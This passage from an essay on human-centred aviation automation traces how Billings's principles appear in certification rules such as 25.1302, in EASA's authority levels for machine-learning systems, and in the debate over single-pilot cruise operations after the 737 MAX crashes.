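The first major result was a 2006 US rule on autopilots. Under the rule, an autopilot must not create a potential hazard when the crew pushes or pulls against it, as one did at Nagoya. The cockpit must also show the current mode and any change of mode, and the position of a switch does not count as an indication.

A working group of regulators and manufacturers began drafting a broader rule in 1999. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency adopted it in 2007 as CS 25.1302, and the FAA adopted nearly the same wording in 2013 as section 25.1302. The rule covers equipment the crew uses from their seats, and the manufacturer has to show that trained pilots can safely perform every task the equipment is meant for.

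| Billings's principle | Nearest requirement in 25.1302 |
|---|---|
| The pilot must be in command | The crew can intervene in a manner appropriate to the task |
| The pilot must be involved | None |
| The pilot must be informed | Clear, usable information for each task, including the effects of the crew's own actions where safety depends on them |
| Automation must be predictable | Behaviour that matters in operation is predictable and unambiguous |
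| Automation must monitor the pilot | Equipment helps the crew manage reasonably foreseeable errors, as far as practicable |
| Each element must know the others' intent | None stated |

The rule closely matches the principle on predictability, but it contains no statement that the pilot has final authority. Its requirement that pilots be able to intervene appropriately is weaker, and an aircraft with hard limits can meet it. The rule omits pilot involvement because certification rules govern equipment, and whether pilots stay involved depends largely on how an airline uses that equipment. The FAA addresses involvement through advice to airlines, such as a 2022 circular that encourages regular hand flying.

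The rule has had little chance to change the cockpits of the airliners most passengers fly on. Airbus designed the A320 and A330, and Boeing the 737, 777 and 787, before the FAA adopted it. When a manufacturer updates an old type, it can often follow older rules for the parts it has not significantly changed.

### Why principles are hard to certify

Unlike testing whether a wing survives 3.75 g, testing whether a computer is predictable requires deciding who has to predict it. Section 25.1302 refers to qualified pilots trained on the equipment, which is reasonable because understanding an airliner takes training. But it allows a manufacturer to answer a complaint about confusing logic by promising more training. A manufacturer could have defended the automatic throttle of the 777 that crashed at San Francisco this way.

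Trials with real crews help, but they are too small to find uncommon mistakes. Suppose the design of a cockpit function leads pilots into a dangerous error once in every 1,000 uses. If 20 crews each use it ten times in a simulator, there is an 82 per cent chance that none of them will make the error. An airline fleet that used the function ten million times a year would produce about 10,000 such errors. To be 95 per cent confident that the rate was below one in 1,000, the manufacturer would need about 3,000 uses without an error, and it might have to start again after any change to the design.

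In safety assessments, engineers calculate how often a sensor or computer will fail, but not how often the crew will make a mistake, which regulators' guidance has long treated as impractical to estimate numerically. If correcting a failure takes no exceptional skill or strength, the manufacturer may generally assume that the crew will correct it. The assessment then combines a calculated failure rate with a crew response that is, in effect, treated as certain.

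More specific rules would be easier to enforce but would become outdated. The 1996 team described an airline that wanted to use satellite navigation for its approaches, which most people agreed would be safer. The FAA's criteria for connecting the receiver to the older equipment were so rigid and costly that the airline gave up. But the team found that without specific criteria, each official's opinion became the standard, and two FAA offices could reach different decisions about the same aircraft.

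Section 25.1302 is a compromise between the two. It states general aims and leaves the manufacturer and regulator to agree on the evidence. This works if the regulator has specialists who can challenge the manufacturer's assumptions and joins the project early enough for a challenge to affect the design.

### The law of 2020

In 2020, after the 737 MAX crashes, a US House committee reported that Boeing had assumed pilots would react to an unwanted MCAS command within four seconds, although one of its test pilots had taken more than ten seconds in a simulator in 2012.

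Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act that December. Manufacturers must now tell the FAA about any system that can change an aircraft's flight path or speed without a command from the crew. The manuals must describe the system and explain what to do if it goes wrong. These requirements make Billings's information principle enforceable, because an inspector can check whether a manual contains the description, though not whether pilots will remember it.

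The act also told the FAA to require that safety assessments of significant design changes consider how failures affect the whole aircraft and assume realistic pilot response times. "Realistic" is hard to define. If the average crew responds in four seconds, many crews take longer, and those crews are more likely to crash. Response times also depend on how many other alarms are sounding, as the Lion Air crew found. The new safety assessment rules that the FAA issued in August 2024 deal mainly with hidden failures. They require designers to minimise crew errors that could create further hazards, but they don't specify how quickly a pilot should be assumed to react.

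Another part of the act barred the FAA from approving new airliners after December 2022 unless they had a modern alerting system, which sorts warnings by urgency. The 737 MAX does not have one. When Boeing missed the deadline for certifying two more versions, Congress exempted them on the condition that Boeing add another source of angle of attack data and a way to silence false stall and overspeed warnings. Supporters of the exemption argued that pilots who switched between versions of the 737 would be safer if all of them had the same alerts. That argument is human-centered, but it can justify keeping an old design indefinitely.

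### Were the guidelines forgotten?

In 2006 the FAA's advisers and an industry safety group began a study to update the 1996 report (Flight Safety Foundation, 2006). The PARC/CAST Flight Deck Automation Working Group (2013) delivered 29 findings and 18 recommendations. It found that pilots still confused autopilot modes, made mistakes programming the flight management system, and sometimes relied too much on automation and hesitated to intervene.

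Gawron (2019), in *Automation in Aviation*, reviewed the research and accident analyses of the late twentieth century and urged the designers of autonomous aircraft to apply them "lest we repeat the mistakes of the past." Her examples go back well before Billings. In 1977, Elwyn Edwards listed seven questions for designers, including whether pilots would perform worse if an equipment failure suddenly put them back in control. The crew of Air France Flight 447 faced that situation in 2009.

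The repetition does not prove that the guidelines had no effect. Accident rates fell over the same period, and mode confusion might have been worse without the guidelines. "Forgotten" is not quite accurate either, because official bodies have kept restating the ideas, and ICAO still calls a human-centred approach key to designing automation. But a designer could agree with every principle without changing how they design.

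Defenders of the principles can reply that they were never meant to test a finished design. Billings wanted to start a discussion between designers and pilots, and ICAO's manual calls the principles a template through which to filter each new piece of automation. On this view, the principles are useful because they prompt questions while changes are still cheap. The 1996 team found that manufacturers often brought in human factors specialists after deciding what a system would do. By then, the only affordable remedy for a confusing function might be a new procedure or another page in the aircraft's manual.

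The best case for the principles is that they raise the right questions about a design, but this helps only if someone has to answer them. Doubt about the display involved in the Strasbourg crash had come up during certification, and in 2015 a Boeing engineer asked whether a single faulty sensor could trigger MCAS. Both concerns were justified, but both designs went into service unchanged.

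## Do the principles hold for learning systems and fewer pilots?

In 1991, Billings wrote that artificial intelligence held exciting promise but that nobody yet understood its limits. He expected "smart" systems to reach cockpits slowly, after long trials in places where mistakes matter less. He thought designers should first use them for non-critical functions, such as managing information in an electronic library.

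Billings also preferred systems that give advice over ones that make decisions. Researchers were building aids that used well-understood rules to offer pilots and controllers several options to choose from. If a system did make decisions, Billings thought it should probably not adapt, because adapting would make it less predictable. Captains get used to inexperienced copilots who improve with practice, but he expected captains to have less confidence in a changing machine whose workings were less clear.

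Billings warned that pilots might come to rely on a machine's decisions, and that a poor decision could be much harder to detect than a misbehaving subsystem. A failing hydraulic pump shows up as low pressure, but bad advice about where to divert can look just like good advice. To find the error, the pilot has to redo the work the aid was supposed to save.

### Who has authority over a learning system?

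In machine learning, a computer learns its behaviour from data instead of following rules that a programmer wrote. EASA classifies these systems mainly by how much authority they have. The levels below come from its 2024 concept paper on machine learning and a summary it gave to Asian and Pacific regulators (EASA, 2026).

| Level | What the system does | Who has authority |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Gathers and analyses information, with no link to a decision | Nobody needs it, as there is no decision |
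| 1 | Helps a person to decide | The person decides and acts |
| 2 | Can choose and carry out actions | The person oversees the system and can override it at any time |
| 3 | Makes and carries out decisions | The system, with a person monitoring it remotely or not involved at all |

Level 1 systems give the kind of advice Billings favoured. Level 2 preserves his command principle by letting the person override the system at any time. This goes further than 25.1302, the general cockpit rule, and a machine-learning version of the A320's hard limits would not qualify. In the concept paper, EASA left Level 3 for later, noting that transferring authority to the machine would raise new questions about accountability.

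EASA also restricts where learning systems may be used. Aviation engineers grade software and hardware by the worst harm an error could cause, and grades A and B cover catastrophic and hazardous effects. EASA said it would initially accept models trained on labelled examples only at grade C or lower. For models that find patterns in unlabelled data, it would accept only grade D, where the effects are minor. It will revisit these limits as it gains experience. The limits are close to Billings's advice to start with non-critical functions, although grade C still includes failures that could significantly increase a crew's workload.

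These documents are guidance, and binding rules are still being developed. In November 2025, EASA proposed detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in response to the European Union's AI Act. AIN's *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation* (2025) described this as the first part of a two-stage proposal. In June 2026, EASA (2026) published a draft of its next concept paper, which adds Level 3 and reinforcement learning, where a system learns by trial and error. By September, according to AVweb's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*, the agency was working out how to apply its framework to particular parts of aviation.

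The FAA's position is similar. Its 2024 roadmap for AI safety assurance calls for an incremental approach that starts with lower-risk uses. It also distinguishes "learned" AI, which stays fixed after training, from "learning" AI, which keeps changing in service.

### Is a frozen model predictable?

EASA's 2024 guidance covers models that developers train in advance and freeze before approval, so it follows Billings's advice against adaptation. Freezing a model lets the regulator examine the same version that will fly.

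It does not make the model predictable to a pilot. The automatic throttle that surprised the 777 pilot at San Francisco also had fixed logic, but he could have learned its rules. A neural network may have millions of numerical settings and no rule simple enough to teach, and a small change in its input can sometimes change its output.

To partly make up for this, EASA asks developers to show that their training data is complete and representative, and that the model works on data it was not trained on. A runway-recognition model that makes no errors on three million test images has an error rate below one in a million, with 95 per cent confidence, but only if the images resemble what the aircraft will meet. If few of them show snow or low sun, the result is weak evidence of how the model will perform in those conditions. EASA therefore also wants developers to define the conditions in which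 the model may operate.

EASA also asks for explainability, which it defines as the ability to give people "understandable, reliable, and relevant information" on how a system produces its results. Engineers and accident investigators need detailed explanations, while pilots need explanations they can use in flight. EASA hopes that explanations will help pilots anticipate what a system will do. An explanation given after the system has acted can't help pilots anticipate that action, though such explanations may help them anticipate later ones over time.

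EASA accepts that nobody may be able to explain the "black box" fully, and in that case wants other measures to deal with the remaining risk. A regulator could therefore approve a frozen model whose individual answers nobody can predict, based on testing, explanation and safeguards. But a cockpit system would still have to meet the predictability requirement in 25.1302. Conventional software that rejects any answer outside fixed bounds could satisfy both demands. Pilots would know the limits of what the system could do, even though they could not predict each answer. The redesigned MCAS has a safeguard of this kind, a limit on how far it can move the tailplane.

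Most of Billings's recommendations on AI therefore remain in current policy. The main exception is his preference for aids that work from understood rules, which a neural network cannot satisfy even when it only gives advice.

### One pilot in the cruise

European rules require two pilots on jet airliners. Long flights often carry one or two more so pilots can take turns resting. Aircraft manufacturers have proposed letting one pilot fly alone for part of the cruise while the other sleeps, so that some of these flights would need only two pilots. A longer-term idea is to fly the whole way with one pilot.

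The manufacturers argue that existing automation performs most tasks in cruise. They would add better cockpit systems, help from the ground and equipment to detect an incapacitated pilot. There is a precedent in European guidance, which lets one pilot take a "controlled rest" of up to 45 minutes while the other flies, but the proposed solo periods would last two hours or more.

EASA commissioned a study of whether extended minimum-crew operations (eMCOs) and single-pilot operations (SiPOs) could be as safe as flying with two pilots. In *Final Report on Risk Assessment for eMCOs and SiPOs*, Rutten, Zon and Roelen (2025) examined events such as engine failures, fires and medical emergencies, using a large survey of pilots and experiments in A320 and A350 simulators.

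When nothing went wrong, pilots flying alone in the A320 simulator rated their workload as comfortable or lower, but they were bored, and 80 per cent of the crews reported high fatigue during the solo period. Several pilots thought they had briefly fallen asleep. In the other experiment, a pilot dealing with a medical emergency chose the wrong airport to divert to, and the crew corrected the mistake only after the second pilot came back.

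Crews handled an engine fire equally well whether or not they had just cut short a solo period. This is weak evidence for the idea, because few crews took part and the resting pilot was already awake and in the cockpit when the fire began.

A sleeping pilot is much less useful than one who is awake but outside the cockpit. People think less clearly just after waking, and earlier research suggests that this can last up to 35 minutes. The researchers concluded that the waking pilot should not fly or make decisions straight away. Participants doubted that pilots, especially captains, would follow such a rule in an emergency. Air France Flight 447 hit the sea little more than four minutes after its trouble began, so a pilot who waited even 20 minutes would be no help in a similar case. However, that flight had two pilots at the controls throughout, so having a second pilot does not guarantee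 safety.

Loss of cabin pressure leaves even less time. At 35,000 feet, a pilot may have only 15 to 30 seconds of useful consciousness after a rapid decompression. The sleeping pilot would have to wake, understand what had happened and put on a mask within that time.

The solo pilot also has to stay strapped in throughout the shift, which lasted 150 minutes in the experiments, but healthy pilots go to the toilet on average a little more than every two hours.

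### When nobody is watching

The report puts the probability of sudden, complete incapacitation among airline pilots aged 55 to 65 at around one in a million. If that is an hourly rate, and airlines make 500,000 flights a year with five hours of solo flying on each, two or three pilots a year would be incapacitated while alone at the controls.

The autopilot would normally keep the aircraft flying safely, but something has to detect that the pilot is incapacitated and wake the other pilot. In a 1971 simulator study of subtle incapacitation, the second pilot took an average of 90 seconds to notice. Rutten and colleagues found no single instrument that could detect every form of incapacitation. Cameras can track a pilot's eyelids, for example, but sunglasses and changing light may stop them from working. A device like those on trains could require the pilot to respond regularly, but it might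 interrupt the pilot's work.

Cabin crew could check on the pilot every 15 minutes. If the pilot collapsed at a random moment between visits, the crew would find out after seven and a half minutes on average, five times as long as the second pilot took in the 1971 study. They might also fail to notice that a pilot who was awake was confused, and cargo flights may have no cabin crew.

The effect on Billings's chain depends on who is still able to act.

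| Principle | One pilot flying, the other asleep | Pilot flying incapacitated, the other asleep | Only pilot aboard incapacitated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Command | Holds, though the captain may be the one asleep | Fails until the other pilot takes over | Fails, unless someone on the ground can take command |
| Involvement | Depends on one pilot who may be bored and tired | Fails | Fails |
| Information | Reaches one pilot; the other needs a briefing | Reaches nobody | Reaches nobody aboard |
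| Monitoring the automation | Continues without a second pilot to catch mistakes | Fails | Fails, except from the ground |
| Predictable automation | Still useful | Useful again once the other pilot is alert | Useful only to people on the ground |
| Automation that monitors the pilot | Needed to catch drowsiness | Needed to raise the alarm | Needed to start a landing or call for help |
| Shared intent | Depends on a good handover | The waking pilot has to work out the plan alone | Controllers have to learn the plan from the machine |

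A machine that monitors the crew is an extra safeguard when there are two alert pilots, but the rest of the system depends on it when there is only one. If the only pilot aboard is incapacitated, the aircraft needs something like Garmin's Autoland or a pilot on the ground. Without a pilot on the ground, the aircraft is temporarily autonomous, which Billings's definition of human-centered automation excludes.

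A lone pilot can also be a threat, as on Germanwings Flight 9525. If pilots flew alone in cruise, each would have the chance to lock the other out for hours at a time.

### The argument over the study

Rutten and colleagues concluded that nobody can currently show that the solo cruise is as safe as flying with two pilots. They singled out the detection of incapacitation, the effects of waking and the loss of cross-checks, in which one pilot catches the other's mistakes. They did not show that the idea is unsafe. The manufacturers had not given the researchers details of the planned systems, so the researchers could not assess how well those systems would work.

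EASA accepted the conclusion and decided to concentrate on developing new technology for cockpits with two pilots. It thinks a future "Smart Cockpit", which would reduce workload, monitor the crew's alertness and prevent security threats, might eventually make other crew arrangements possible. The technology would first have to be proven in normal flights with two pilots. This order is sensible because a second pilot is there to cope if the equipment fails, and airlines can compare the equipment's alarms with what actually happened. But these flights will not show how pilots behave when they are alone for hours.

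IFALPA, the international federation of airline pilots' associations, went further. It told ICAO that automation can make two pilots safer but cannot replace one of them without compromising safety, and it questioned whether anyone could ever reduce the new risks to a tolerable level. The study supports the federation's worries about workload and fatigue, but it does not show that these problems are permanent. The unions also have an interest in protecting pilots' jobs, as manufacturers do in selling aircraft.

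AFM.aero's *European Regulator Rules Out Single-Pilot Airline Operations Amid Safety Concerns* (2025) quotes Airbus as accepting the study's findings and wanting "a well-rested and competent human pilot in command" for the foreseeable future. That position is consistent with Billings's principles, but it does not specify how many pilots there should be. The European Cockpit Association, which represents pilots, called the study a "reality check" and warned that the motives for cutting crews remained.

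Those motives are largely financial, yet Rutten and colleagues expected no economic benefit because they assumed that regulators would leave the limits on pilots' working hours unchanged. The proposal is meant to let two pilots make longer flights than they can now, so this assumption removes most of the saving. Airlines would have more reason to want the change than the study suggests.

As of late 2026, European airliners still need two pilots. EASA has said it does not foresee single-pilot airline flights within a decade. In *Single-Pilot Operations Run Out Of Steam In Europe*, Dubois expected that projects such as Airbus's Dragonfly, which explores automated flight, would remain in research for some years. EASA's work on Level 3 does not contradict this, because the framework covers all of aviation, including drones.

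### Shneiderman's two dimensions

The manufacturers' case depends on the assumption that better automation could give a lone pilot as much control as two pilots have now. A general argument by Ben Shneiderman, a computer scientist at the University of Maryland, could support this assumption. In *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence* (2020), he argued that scales such as Sheridan's ten levels mislead designers into thinking that more automation must mean less human control. He proposed measuring the two separately and usually aiming for high levels of both. A digital camera, for instance, automates many settings while the photographer chooses the picture.

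Much of Shneiderman's argument resembles Billings's. In "Human-Centered AI", an essay in *Issues in Science and Technology*, Shneiderman wrote that people are responsible for outcomes, so they must be able to anticipate what their machines will do. He wanted every robot to carry the equivalent of a flight data recorder. But he rejected computers as teammates, whereas Billings had compared automation to another crew member. Regulators also disagree on this. EASA calls its Level 2 "human-AI teaming", while the FAA warns in its roadmap against treating AI as if it were a person.

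Shneiderman is also more willing to let machines act alone. He accepts full computer control where people have no time to intervene, as with airbags and pacemakers, provided that designers test the systems extensively. He warns against too much human control as well as too much automation. His example of too much automation is MCAS, which he says Boeing left out of the manual because its designers believed it could not fail. The investigations suggest that the mistake was instead to assume that pilots would easily correct a failure.

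His claim that high automation and high control can coexist is right when the person and the machine control different things. When a pilot chooses a heading and the autopilot holds it, the pilot loses no control that matters. As Airbus argues, the A320's limit on angle of attack can even increase the pilot's usable control. But if a pilot wants 3 g and the computer allows only 2.5 g, either the pilot's command or the computer's limit has to prevail, and measuring control and automation separately does not settle which. Control also takes attention, so a drowsy pilot alone over the Pacific may have full authority over a highly automated aircraft but exercise little of it.

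The balance is hard to strike, as one of Shneiderman's own examples shows. He praises the interlocks that stop pilots from using reverse thrust until a landing-gear sensor detects that the aircraft is on the ground, but an interlock of this kind contributed to the A320 accident at Warsaw that Rogers cited. Reverse thrust in flight can destroy an aircraft, so the interlock is probably still worth having, but the case for it depends on how often pilots would make that mistake and how often the sensors would be wrong.
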